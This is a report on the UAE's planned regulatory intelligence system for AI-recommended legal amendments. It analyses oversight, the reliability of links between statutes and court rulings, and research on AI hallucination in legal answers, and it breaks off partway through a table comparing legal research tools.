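# AI recommendations for changing the law: how reliable they are and what oversight they need

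## The UAE plan and how it would enter lawmaking

An AI recommendation for changing the law is an artificial intelligence system's proposal that a government add, change or repeal a particular rule. Governments constantly revise their laws, and the work is slow because someone has to notice that a rule is out of date or conflicts with another, find every other law that refers to it, check how the courts have interpreted it, estimate what a change would do, and write the new text. Some governments have started to use software for parts of this work. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has announced an unusually complete version. In April 2025, its Cabinet decided to build a system that connects the country's laws with court rulings and government data, tracks the laws' daily effects, and regularly suggests updates.

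Whether this is a good idea depends mostly on how often such recommendations are right and on who catches the wrong ones. Both answers vary across the series of quite different tasks that make up "AI lawmaking", since a system can be good at one and poor at the next.

In this report, a *provision* is a single rule in a law or regulation, usually an article, section or paragraph. A *recommendation* is an AI system's proposal to add, change or repeal a named provision.

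### What the Cabinet approved

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, including Abu Dhabi and Dubai. They united in 1971 under a temporary constitution, which according to Chambers' *United Arab Emirates* became permanent in 1996. Federal law covers the whole country, and each emirate also makes its own local laws, so a business may have to check both, as well as court rulings, to find the rules on a subject.

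On 14 April 2025, the UAE Cabinet, chaired by the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, approved a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem". Dubai Media Office published the official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The Cabinet also approved a new Regulatory Intelligence Office to lead the ecosystem, inside the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, the staff that serves the Cabinet. The office is to work with federal and local authorities and with private companies. The plan centres on one large database of federal and local legislation, court rulings, government procedures and public services.

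The system would use this database to follow new laws in other countries in real time and assess whether they matter for the UAE. It would also look for gaps and inconsistencies in the country's own law. In Sheikh Mohammed's words, it would track "the daily impact of laws on our people and economy" and "regularly suggest updates to our legislation". The regular suggestions are unusual because most legal software responds only when a user asks a question, whereas this system would send recommendations on its own schedule and officials would have to deal with them as they came in.

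The Cabinet's widely repeated claim that the system would speed up the legislative process by "up to 70 percent" is unclear. The Cabinet gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell how long a law takes now. A 70 percent speedup could mean cutting the time by 70 percent, so that ten months become three, or working 1.7 times as fast, so that ten months become just under six. "Up to" makes the figure a maximum, so the average speedup is unknown. The Cabinet also applied the figure to research, drafting, evaluation and enactment together. Software can plausibly shorten the research, but people spend much of the enactment stage reading, arguing and signing, and that time can be cut substantially only if they do less of these things.

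### From the first briefing to the 2027 opening

A month later the General Secretariat explained the plan to more than 120 officials from federal and local bodies. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) gives the reasons for it: the number of regulations has grown a lot, some are redundant or overlap, and people struggle to keep track of them. This is a fair description of most countries' statute books, and it is a better argument for the system than speed. The system is supposed to help from the first idea for a regulation, through drafting, to measuring its effects before and after it comes into force. The General Secretariat now expected the legislative cycle to shrink "from months to weeks".

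The briefing went much further on enforcement than the April announcement. The General Secretariat wants to connect the system directly to government databases, so that it can monitor and immediately enforce laws and "automatically achieve legislative compliance". For example, if the Cabinet changed who qualifies for a certain licence, the licensing database could apply the new test as soon as it took effect, without clerks having to read a circular or be retrained. This would be convenient if the new test were right, but it would also remove the delay during which staff at a counter might have noticed that it was wrong.

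At the same briefing, the General Secretariat confirmed that human legislators will approve and issue regulations, and called AI "a supporting tool, not a substitute for human diligence". Officials have repeated this at every later stage.

In January 2026 the government presented a white paper on the system at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The General Secretariat developed it with Presight, an AI company that is part of the Abu Dhabi group G42, and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Both firms are also partners in the project. PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* calls the white paper a "road map" and mentions a strategic partnership with the government, while Presight (2026) published almost the same text as the government.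 The government, Presight and PwC are therefore not disinterested judges of whether the system will work.

The white paper's central idea is the Unified Regulatory Digital Twin. Engineers use the term "digital twin" for a computer model of a real object, such as a jet engine, that they keep up to date with measurements from the object. The UAE's twin would model its legal system. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* quotes the definition as "a real-time, virtual mirror of the UAE's entire regulatory system". The twin would hold legislation and case law from the whole country in a form that computers can process. This would include the two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, which have their own rules and courts. A user could describe a situation and get the laws that apply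 to it, or ask how a proposed law would interact with existing ones.

UAE Legislation's official list of functions is longer. The twin is meant to monitor changes in real time, propose legislative amendments, interact with services in the field, connect to enforcement and to the courts' application of the law, and simulate effects on the economy and society. Retrieving the laws that apply to a situation is a demanding but familiar kind of search. Simulating an amendment's effect on an economy is harder. Economists with plenty of time and data regularly get such predictions wrong, and they have no equivalent of the known physics used to simulate a jet engine.

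Two other parts of the white paper concern control. Under a framework called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, humans stay the decision-makers at every critical point. The Regulatory Intelligence Innovation Loop is a procedure for proposing, evaluating, piloting and deploying new uses of AI in the system. Pinsent Masons report that the white paper also puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law", a principle that is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent figure. If the government means this, speed is the wrong measure of the project, and it is odd that speed is still the only result for which officials give a number.

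Maryam bint Ahmed Al Hammadi, the minister in charge and Secretary-General of the Cabinet, said in Davos that the UAE had already updated 90 percent of its federal legislation, the state news agency reported in WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). She presented this as the groundwork for the AI system, which was still in development. Since the UAE managed to revise nearly all of its federal law before the system existed, slow lawmaking was perhaps not its most pressing problem. The more pressing one may well be keeping so many recent changes consistent with each other.

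The latest official account is a speech Al Hammadi gave at Dubai Future Week in November 2026. The most detailed report of it is an Arabic newspaper article of 20 November, Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The system now uses "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. It connects legislation with court rulings, government services and public opinion, which the Cabinet did not mention in April 2025. It identifies gaps and proposes drafts for specialists to review, and it tracks how laws are enforced and what effects they have in real time. The government is still developing the system and aims to open it in 2027 to federal and local government bodies, legislators and legal specialists.

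The April 2025 wording was that the system "will accelerate" lawmaking by up to 70 percent. Nineteen months later, WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026) used the softer "aims to". The later wording is accurate, because no official has yet published a measured time saving.

To show what can go wrong, Al Hammadi also gave the example of an AI agent that processes an application for a trade licence and issues it. This is quick, but in her view the applicant must also be treated fairly, know which body is responsible, and be able to object to a mistaken or biased decision. Her example involves a single applicant, whereas a mistaken legal provision does the same harm to everyone it covers, and it is less obvious to whom they should object.

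### How a federal law is made

Under the UAE constitution, the Cabinet prepares a bill and sends it to the Federal National Council, an assembly of 40 members. The emirates' rulers appoint half of them and an electoral college chooses the other half. The assembly debates the bill and can approve, amend or reject it. The Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates, then ratifies the bill, and the President signs and promulgates it. The Federal National Council's role is largely advisory, because the President and the Supreme Council can enact a bill despite its objections.

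The President and the Cabinet can take a shorter route when the Supreme Council is not in session and the matter is urgent. Together they can issue a decree-law, which has the force of law at once. They must put it before the Supreme Council within a week, and the Federal National Council is informed afterwards. Decree-laws can cover ordinary subjects. According to the Dubai Media Office, at the meeting where it approved the AI plan, the Cabinet also adopted a guide to public benefit institutions that rests on a federal decree-law. The Cabinet also issues its own decisions, which rank below laws, and is preparing one on driverless vehicles, according to Al Bayan.

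A recommendation would enter before any of this begins. The Regulatory Intelligence Office belongs to the General Secretariat, which serves the Cabinet, where bills start. A recommendation would therefore naturally go from the system to the office, then to a ministry or the Cabinet, and reach others only as a finished bill. By the time the Federal National Council debates the text, it looks like any other government bill, and members may have no way to tell that the idea came from an AI system or what the system based it on. A decree-law takes effect without prior debate in the Council, and a recommendation for a Cabinet decision may never have to go outside the Cabinet and its General Secretariat.

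At the local level, a Dubai government body that wants new legislation must first submit a study of why it is needed and consult the people it may affect, as the secretary-general of the emirate's Supreme Legislation Committee explains in Al Bayan's *أحمد بن مسحار*. The study must also consider alternatives, such as amending an existing law or changing how officials apply it. The committee has its own model for estimating the effects of legislation in advance and tracking them afterwards. This process would also be a sensible check on AI recommendations, because a system designed to suggest updates tends to favour changing the text, even when it may be better to keep the law as it is and train the inspectors. The government's announcements do not make clear how a federal office's recommendations on local provisions would pass through local committees of this kind.

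The public can also review drafts, at least sometimes. UAE Government's *Where to find UAE federal laws* describes the official platform for federal legislation, which holds more than 1,000 laws and regulations, as a place where people and companies can take part in reviewing drafts, within set rules.

### Five degrees of involvement

Press reports in April 2025 tended to say that AI would write the UAE's laws. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* had the country putting AI "in the driver's seat of legislation". Phrases like this run together at least five different things that a system might do:

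1. Searching. A person asks which provisions deal with a subject, and the system finds them.
2. Flagging. The system points, without anyone asking, to a possible fault, such as two provisions that conflict or a reference to a law that no longer exists.
3. Recommending. The system proposes what to do about the fault.
4. Drafting. The system writes the new text.
5. Enacting. The system's text becomes law without a human decision.

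The widest gap in this list is probably between flagging and recommending. Suppose one provision gives tenants 30 days' notice of a rent increase and another gives them 60. A lawyer can read both and check in a few minutes whether they conflict. A recommendation to keep the 60 days also depends on a prediction about the effects of the longer period. And it involves a political choice that reading can't show to be correct, which is to put helping tenants plan ahead of letting landlords adjust.

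Neighbouring Qatar has mostly limited AI to reviewing draft laws. Zawya's *Qatar introduces AI-powered legislative adviser* describes the country's Smart Legislative Advisor, which compares drafts with similar laws in the region and worldwide, checks them against the constitution and existing legislation, and proofreads the language. People decide whether a new law is needed and write the drafts. The UAE plan covers the first four degrees and reserves the fifth for humans.

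That reservation is important but limited. A minister who approves an amendment will usually rely on a summary of the problem, a list of the affected provisions and an estimate of the effects. If the same system produced all three, the minister still has the authority to decide but little independent information to base the decision on. Direct enforcement makes this more serious, because the approval is then the last human act before the new rule applies to people.

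### What "reliably" has to mean

A *large language model*, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and analyse language, would presumably do much of the system's reading and writing. Such a model builds its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, rather than looking the answer up. It can therefore summarise a statute that was not in its training data, but it can also produce a *hallucination*, a false statement or invented source presented as fact, such as an article number that looks real but does not exist.

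The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system first fetches documents and then answers from them. The UAE's database would suit this method well. The method helps because the model works from the actual text and a reader can check the answer against the source. But the system may still fetch the wrong law or an old version of the right one, or it may fetch the right text and misread it.

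A reliable recommendation has to be correct about the law, meaning the text now in force as the courts interpret it. It also has to be complete, because an amendment that fixes one provision but overlooks three others that depend on it can make matters worse. Finally, it has to be right about the effects of the change, and it has to be stable.

Two standard measures, precision and recall, capture much of the first two. *Precision* is the share of a system's flags that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the items it should flag that it does flag. If a body of law contains 100 real conflicts, and a system flags 80 pairs of provisions, of which lawyers find that 60 really conflict, its precision is 75 percent (60 out of 80) and its recall is 60 percent (60 out of 100). A developer can usually raise one measure by accepting a lower score on the other. For example, a system that flags anything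 slightly suspicious will miss few conflicts but raise many false alarms.

Precision is also easier to measure than recall, because lawyers only have to check the flags. Measuring recall requires knowing about the 40 conflicts the system missed, and in a real legal system nobody has that list. An office that looks only at the flags it receives could be satisfied with a system that misses half the problems.

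The stability of AI recommendations gets less attention than it should. Developers commonly set language models to choose words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer an hour later. A slight change in the question's wording or a new version of the model can also change the answer. If a model recommends repealing a provision on Monday and keeping it on Thursday, the conflicting answers show that the system is unstable and don't help the office decide what to do with the provision. An office can easily check for this by asking several times, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that a recommendation is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

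Errors also add up from one step to the next. Suppose that a recommendation depends on five steps: linking a provision to the right court rulings, reading it correctly, finding a real fault in it, predicting what a change would do, and drafting the amendment. Suppose further that each step comes out right 95 percent of the time, and that the steps are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five are right is

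0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

or about 77 percent. Out of 1,000 recommendations, some 226 would contain at least one error. With steps that are right 90 percent of the time, only 59 percent of recommendations would be free of error. To get 95 percent of them right from end to end, each step would have to be right about 99 percent of the time.

Real steps are not independent, because a system that misreads a provision will probably also misjudge what changing it would do. The share of recommendations without errors could be anywhere from 75 percent, if no two errors fall on the same recommendation, to 95 percent, if the errors always fall on the same ones. The 95 percent accuracy assumed for each step is only an illustration, and some steps are surely much harder than others. The calculation also leaves out human checks between the steps, which could catch a bad reading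 before anyone bases a forecast on it. Still, it shows that a good score on one task, such as answering questions about statutes, is rather weak evidence of the quality of the final recommendation.

### First reactions, and what the government has not disclosed

Researchers raised the matter of reliability within days. Their first comments appeared in the Financial Times on 20 April, in *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (Cornish, 2025), which included Marina De Vos of the University of Bath and Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute. The institute's notice of the same title (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025) sums up the experts' warning as one about "reliability". Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws* is slightly more specific, warning that models may misinterpret complex texts or make proposals that people would find unacceptable. McBride saw the country's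 centralised government as an advantage for the plan. Centralisation probably does help get the system built, but it also means that fewer independent bodies have the power to stop a bad recommendation.

Others thought the alarm was overdone. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, notes that people widely greeted the plan "with astonishment", and points out that other countries already use AI to write legislation. That weakens the official claim to a world first, although the scale of the UAE's database and the system's regular, unprompted suggestions still set the plan apart. The 15 May version of the essay, Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025), ends with the condition that the UAE should build such a government to empower people, and that its residents should hold it to that. It cites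 experiments in France, Scotland, Taiwan and elsewhere that use AI to listen to constituents. The UAE later took a small step in this direction by adding public opinion to the system's inputs, although collecting opinions as data does not in itself give people a say.

None of these commentators had results to work from, and the official accounts up to November 2026 still give none. They do not name the language models that the system uses. They report no tests of the system, such as its precision or recall on UAE law, a comparison with human lawyers, or its performance in Arabic, the language in which the UAE makes its laws. They also do not say how many recommendations the system has produced, how many of them officials have accepted, or whether a bill must disclose that it began as one of these recommendations.

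Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, infers from the white paper's promise of human command that the UAE has kill switches and audit trails in mind as safeguards. Audit trails are stored records of what a system received, what it produced and what people did with the output. She may be right, and both would be good to have, but the government's own announcements mention neither. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *UAE AI Justice Atlas* notes that the country's general AI guidelines are non-binding.

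Some of this silence is normal for a project still in development, but it will be harder to excuse once government bodies and legislators start using the system in 2027. Before then, the government could publish a test of the system on a sample of existing UAE laws without revealing anything secret. Those users would learn more from the test than from the 70 percent figure.

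## Linking legislation with court rulings

People who read only the text of a law can easily get the law wrong, because the courts may have decided that an article does not cover a certain group, or that "promptly" means within ten days. The UAE's database therefore has to link each provision to the rulings that interpret it. Most of this work is clerical, but a wrong link can cause errors in every later step.

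In an invented example, Article 14 of a tenancy law gave landlords 30 days to return the deposit after a tenant moved out, and an amendment cut this to 14 days from 1 January 2025. One tenant moved out on 20 November 2024, got her deposit back 25 days later, on 15 December, and sued for compensation. In March 2025 the court correctly dismissed her claim, because the 30-day limit still applied when she moved out. But if a database links the ruling to the amended text, the court seems to have wrongly allowed the landlord 25 days instead of 14.

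### Structured text and identifiers

Governments mostly publish laws for people to read. In a PDF, "Article 14" is a line of bold type, and the file has no marker showing a program where the article ends or which paragraph contains the exception. The first step is to convert the text into a structured format. Akoma Ntoso, an international standard for legal documents, labels each chapter, article, paragraph and point so that a program can locate it.

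Even this step can go wrong. In *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, Bui and Tran Minh (2026) applied a structure of this kind to 573,851 Vietnamese legal documents. The catalogue data supplied with the documents listed 34 articles for the 2019 Labour Code, which has 220. Their own software recovered only 186 of the 242 articles in the previous code. A ruling cannot be linked to an article that the software has missed, and the user may never notice the gap.

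Each provision and ruling then needs a permanent identifier. The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) gives laws, their versions and their subdivisions stable web addresses. The European Case Law Identifier (ECLI) gives each ruling a code that combines the country, the court, the year and a number. A law's ordinary number is a poor substitute because laws from different authorities can share the same number. Bui and Tran Minh found that 48 percent of 11,690 document numbers from Vietnamese local authorities belonged to more than one authority, and one number belonged to 72 different decisions. The UAE has far fewer lawmaking authorities, but the federation and the emirates number their laws separately, so an identifier there also has to include who made the law.

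A link between a law and a ruling also has to include the date. A *point-in-time version* is the text of a law as it stood on a given date. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) describes how France's official database gives every article a permanent number and each version of that article its own number. The paper counts an average of 5.7 versions per article in the main French tax code. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94.

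### Finding the citations

Software can now search the rulings for citations. The simplest method is to look for patterns, such as the word "article" followed by a number and the name of a law. This works less well when courts cite laws inconsistently. In *ALARB*, Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025) collected 13,344 Saudi commercial cases and found that courts used different names for the same statute and wrote article numbers in different ways. They had a language model extract the citations twice, with different instructions, and kept everything that either run found. This misses fewer citations, but it also keeps the false ones from both runs.

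Reported accuracy depends a lot on how researchers check it. *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), which covers 100 million Ukrainian court decisions, reports 100 percent precision on a sample of 1,903 citations. But the check was done by a program, which extracted the citations again and looked them up in a list of known legislation. This would catch an article that doesn't exist, but it could miss a citation assigned to the wrong law if that law has an article with the same number. The program also found 86 percent of the citations already on file, but those had been extracted by software too.

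The French study did both kinds of check, and the results differ sharply. A mostly automatic audit of 100 links between tax rulings and articles found precision of 98 to 99 percent. Cymbler and colleagues then annotated every tax-code article cited in 50 full decisions, 116 references in all. Compared with these annotations, the software's precision was 88.6 percent and its recall only 53.4 percent. It found about 62 of the 116 references and added about eight wrong ones. Many of the references it missed were deep inside long decisions.

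The software could sort cases by subject quite well, since it found at least one correct article in 33 of the 34 decisions that cited any. But an official who wants to amend an article needs to know whether any court has ever narrowed it. There may be only one such ruling, and with recall near 50 percent, the database could easily lack the link to it.

A law's exceptions are often in its smallest subdivisions, such as a lettered item in a numbered list, and references to these are another weak spot. *Bundesrecht* (2026) tested a parser for German statutory references on 2,944 hand-annotated examples. The parser did well on the main parts of a reference, but the lowest levels were too rare in the test for a reliable score.

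Other references, such as "the said law" or "Article 101 of this Code", make sense only in context. In the Vietnamese study, the citations came from answers on a legal website rather than from rulings, and 72 percent of them did not name the law. The software looked for clues such as the last law mentioned before the citation. It found a candidate for 92 percent of these unnamed references, but the share it resolved correctly may be well below that. As a stricter test, Bui and Tran Minh checked whether the answer contained at least half of the cited provision's wording. Only 28 percent of all citations passed, but this test is too harsh because a correct paraphrase fails it. The French software also had trouble with "le même code" ("the same code").

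Some rulings name no article. Of the 50 French decisions, 16 named no article of the tax codes. A system can try to work out the relevant provisions from the facts, but this is much harder. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried it by matching the facts of Saudi cases to statutes with similar wording, but they called the results "extremely poor" and switched to multiple-choice questions.

Newer work in Arabic is more encouraging. *Statutory Article Retrieval from Arabic Judicial Narratives* (Shibli, Alhothali and Alharigy, 2026) tested search models on 200 synthetic Saudi divorce cases and 381 articles from the Family Law and the Law of Evidence. Each model was given the facts of a case and scored on how many of the articles cited in the judgment appeared in its first ten results. When one of the better models searched each law separately, it found on average 76 percent of the cited family articles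 but only 30 percent of the cited evidence articles, perhaps because a story about a failed marriage contains few of the words used in rules of evidence. The combined scores for the two laws had looked good, which hid the poor results for the Law of Evidence.

They then had a language model split each story into its disputed issues and write statute-style search queries for each issue. With the same search model, recall rose to 75 percent for the evidence articles but barely changed for the family articles. Some serious misses remained. In one case that depended on WhatsApp messages, the new method's best configuration ranked the article on digital evidence only 28th. A search of all UAE legislation could go wrong in many more ways than a search of two laws.

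### What the court did with the provision

A judge may cite one article to decide the case and others to describe the procedure or answer a lawyer's weak argument. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compared the citations in a set of Italian judgments with those that legal experts considered relevant to the issues. The experts picked only about four per judgment, and taking every citation gave the lowest precision of the methods tested. The French dataset partly addresses this problem by marking the provisions that the Court of Cassation formally lists as the basis of its decision.

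For lawmaking, the database should also record what the court did with the provision. In the deposit case the court *applied* Article 14. Another court might *narrow* the article by holding that it does not cover holiday lets. A third might *disapply* it, refusing to use it because it conflicts with a higher-ranking law. A simple citation count does not distinguish between these outcomes, so an article with 40 citations could be working well or could be one that judges keep setting aside. To tell them apart, the software has to interpret the court's reasoning, which is much harder than spotting an article number.

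### Which version the court applied

A system that holds only current law will fail on questions about past law, however good its language model is. Cymbler and colleagues asked eleven models 209 questions about French tax figures at earlier dates. The models got 3.0 percent right from memory and 2.7 percent right when given the current text of the correct article. With a search system that held the old versions and used the date in the question, they got 98.3 percent right.

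The two low scores are partly a product of the test, because the researchers had selected questions that the models failed and that the current text could not answer. The high score is more informative. It suggests that choosing the version is fairly easy once the database contains all of them and the question gives the right date. (The search system is proprietary, so other researchers can check the published answers but can't rebuild it.)

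But a ruling has no single right date. The deposit case has at least four: the move, the repayment, the lawsuit and the judgment. The French links use the date of the decision, and 97 percent of them point to a version in force on that date. That figure doesn't measure how many point to the version the court applied, because, as the researchers note, courts apply old versions to facts that arose under them. Using the decision date would link the March 2025 judgment to the 14-day text, which is the mistake described earlier.

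Using the date of the facts is usually better, but it can also be wrong. An amending law may contain a transitional provision that applies the new rule to existing tenancies, and new procedural rules often apply at once to pending cases. The system has to read those provisions as well.

These mistakes would also cluster in the period after an amendment. Cases take months or years, so courts keep deciding disputes under the old text for some time after the law changes. If the database links all these rulings to the new text, disobedience will appear to rise sharply just when officials want to know whether the amendment is working. They might then add a penalty for a problem that does not exist.

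The wording of a ruling can help identify which version of a law it cites. A judgment that quotes "thirty days" can hardly be about the 14-day version. Bui and Tran Minh compared the wording of each answer with the different versions of the cited law and reassigned 2,520 citations on this basis. They also found that article numbers are unreliable when a whole code is replaced. Annual leave was in Article 111 of Vietnam's 2012 Labour Code but is in Article 113 of the 2019 code, where Article 111 covers weekly breaks. An old citation of Article 111, if looked up in the new code, therefore leads to an existing article on the wrong subject.

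The UAE faces this problem now, after the recent overhaul of its federal legislation. The country also has a new Civil Transactions Law, the general code for matters such as contracts and compensation, which was the subject of the UAE Ministry of Justice's *Ministry of Justice” Forum Explores the Legislative and Economic Foundations* (2026). Rulings under the old code will remain useful where the new one keeps the same rule, but someone has to match the old articles to the new ones.

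### Storing the links in a knowledge graph

A *knowledge graph* is a database of things and the relations between them. The things could be laws, articles, versions, rulings and courts, and each relation has a type, such as "amends" or "applies". For the deposit case, the graph would contain roughly this:

- Article 14 has version A (30 days, until 31 December 2024) and version B (14 days, from 1 January 2025).
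- The amending law ended version A and created version B.
- The ruling of March 2025 applied version A to events of November and December 2024.

This ruling will then appear when an official asks for the history of Article 14, but not when they ask for all rulings on version B.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) reviews four ways to handle time in such a graph. The simplest is to save a complete copy of the law at each date, but then a search may return ten near-identical copies of an article that never changed. Attaching start and end dates to each relation avoids the copies, but does not by itself record which act made the change. A third approach treats each amendment as an event. In *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025), for example, the event records the text that authorised the change, the versions it created and the dates of validity. Finally, a bitemporal graph stores both when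 each fact was true and when the database recorded it. That would be valuable for the UAE, because officials could later see what data the system held on the day it made a recommendation, even if someone has since corrected it.

The graph should also show how certain each link is. In the Vietnamese graph, each of the 16 million relations is recorded with its source and the method that produced it, and about 302,000 are marked as candidates awaiting review. Without this information, a guess about which law "the said law" refers to looks the same as a citation that names the law in full.

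### Difficulties particular to the UAE

The rulings are in many places because some emirates run their own courts, with separate digital systems. Sharjah launched a platform for its courts, prosecutors and notaries in January 2026, according to The Law Reporters' *Sharjah Unveils Unified Digital Justice System Linking Courts, Notary Services* (2026). Dubai has its own project, and Gulf News' *‘Dubai for Justice’ to unify courts, police, prosecution services* lists the Rental Disputes Center among the partners. A database without that centre's decisions would miss much of what happens to tenants in Dubai.

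The country also has two kinds of legal system. The onshore courts, which are outside the financial free zones, follow the civil-law tradition. Codified statutes are the primary authority in that tradition, as *JuDGE* (2025), a study of Chinese judgments, explains. The courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are common-law courts, where an earlier ruling can itself be binding law. For these courts, the graph therefore needs to link rulings to each other and record when a later court overturns an earlier one. Some rules may exist only in judgments, so a recommendation to change them would have no article to amend. The graph also has to record where each law applies, since federal civil and commercial laws generally do not apply in these zones, while federal criminal law does.

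Researchers have already done part of this work for ADGM. They labelled some of its regulations by hand, trained language models on them and used the models to turn the rest into an open knowledge graph, according to GCC AI Research's *A Case Study for Compliance as Code with Graphs and Language Models*.

Onshore legislation and court proceedings are in Arabic, while the DIFC and ADGM courts work in English. The government wants its system to be bilingual, which helps the many residents who don't read Arabic, but an English translation can lag behind. If someone amends the Arabic text of Article 14 but not the English translation, the two versions give tenants different deadlines. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) suggests storing each dated version of a provision once and attaching the language versions to it. The system could then flag a new version that has no English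 text yet. For onshore law, it should link rulings to the Arabic text.

The onshore courts also publish only some of their judgments, mainly from the higher courts. The government could presumably give its own system access to the rest, but outside lawyers could not check a recommendation based on rulings they can't read.

Two recent projects might supply data. One is a judicial AI platform, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes as launched by the UAE on 28 July 2026. Gulf News' *UAE unveils world’s first fully integrated AI-powered judicial platform* lists functions such as searching legislation and comparing precedents. But in July a steering committee had only approved a work plan, with a first phase due in September and full implementation over the following 18 months, according to Qazinform's *Abu Dhabi unveils world's first AI-powered judicial platform*. The first phase started on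 time, according to WAM's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026). The platform belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi and serves prosecutors and criminal courts, so it would not help with deposits for now.

Its "Judicial Assistant" recommends decisions and drafts judgments with references to legislation and precedents. If the software stored these references in structured form, nobody would have to extract them later. But if the assistant cites the wrong article and a busy judge signs the draft, the error becomes part of an official ruling, and the Cabinet's system may then treat the error as evidence of how courts read the law.

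The other project is a legal language model that Presight, a partner in the Cabinet's project, is developing with the Federal Public Prosecution. Presight (2025) describes the model's main use as translation. The model transcribes and translates interrogations using customisable legal dictionaries, and licensed translators verify translations for judicial purposes. The dictionaries could help match Arabic and English terms. The interrogation records are a much less suitable source because they are confidential and contain what people told investigators rather than what a court decided.

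### Disputes that never reach a ruling

Even a perfect set of links would cover only the disputes that ended in a ruling, and these are unusual. Suppose that 10,000 tenancies end in a year and landlords return 1,000 of the deposits late. Most of the affected tenants don't sue, because the sum is small or they have left the country. Perhaps 60 do, and 40 of them settle because the landlord is plainly late and knows he will lose. The 20 cases that get a ruling are mostly unclear ones, for example where the two sides disagree about whether the period for returning the deposit starts when the tenant hands over the keys or when the contract ends. If tenants win ten of them, someone who looked only at the rulings would conclude that landlords return half of all deposits late, when the true figure is 10 percent.

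The Saudi commercial cases show how lopsided such data can be. Plaintiffs won 62 percent of them and defendants 5 percent, and the courts dismissed the rest. A likely explanation is that people mostly go to court when they expect to win, so these figures don't show how often Saudi companies break their contracts. Abu Shairah and colleagues also generally chose cases that were not too long, which is sensible for a test of language models but makes the sample even less typical.

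An absence of rulings is just as hard to interpret. Article 14 may produce no cases because landlords obey it, or because suing costs more than the deposit. An amendment also changes who sues. After the cut to 14 days, more landlords miss the deadline, so lawsuits could rise even if tenants get their money back sooner. To tell these situations apart, the system would need records of ordinary tenancies that include when tenants moved out and when they were repaid. Court files contain those dates only for the few who sued.

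## How accurately AI reads legal texts

A language model that has the right version of Article 14 and every ruling on it must still interpret them. Any recommendation to change the article depends on a claim about what it requires now.

### Four kinds of error

The mistakes language models make about the law can be divided into four kinds, some much harder to catch than others, though people often call them all "hallucinations". For example, an official might ask a model how long a landlord has to return a deposit, which is now 14 days under Article 14.

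- **Inventing a source.** The model cites a paragraph of Article 14 that doesn't exist, or a ruling that no court ever gave.
- **Citing a real source that does not support the claim.** The model claims that late landlords owe interest and cites Article 14, which exists but doesn't mention interest.
- **Applying a rule wrongly.** The model quotes the 14 days correctly, but concludes that a landlord who repaid on 5 February was on time, although the tenant had moved out on 20 January.
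- **Choosing one reading of an ambiguous text without saying so.** The model counts from the day the tenant handed over the keys, and leaves out that the period might instead start when the contract ends.

A program can catch an invented paragraph by looking it up in the database. Someone has to read the cited article to catch an unsupported citation, and redo the reasoning to catch a wrong application. The hardest error to notice is when the AI chooses between two readings without saying so, because every sentence in the answer may be defensible. This error is also serious for lawmaking, because it hides problems that an amendment could fix, such as an unclear starting date.

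### The first measurements

Invented sources were the first problem to get attention, after a New York lawyer faced sanctions in 2023 for a brief that cited fictional cases from ChatGPT. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured how often models make false statements about case law. They drew random samples of cases from each level of the US federal courts and asked four models about them. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what the court had held or how the case related to another precedent. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Llama 2, the worst of the four, 88 percent.

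These rates cover any false statement about a case, so they don't mean that ChatGPT 4 made up 58 percent of the cases it cited. The models had to answer from memory, and a random sample contains many obscure cases. They were more accurate on newer and better-known cases and on more prominent jurisdictions. This is a bad sign for the UAE, since a model working from memory is probably less accurate on Sharjah's tenancy law than on California's.

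Dahl and colleagues also found that the models often accepted false premises in questions. An official who already wants an amendment might ask why Article 14 fails to protect tenants, and get a list of reasons even if it does protect them.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval reduces invention because the model fills fewer gaps from memory. The software can also link each citation to a document in the database, so a citation to a nonexistent document would have no link. Companies that sell legal research tools promoted these benefits heavily. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

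*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The set included bar-exam problems, points on which American courts disagree, overturned cases and questions with a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand, and a separate grader agreed with 85 percent of the grades in a sample of 48. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct statement with no source.

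| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
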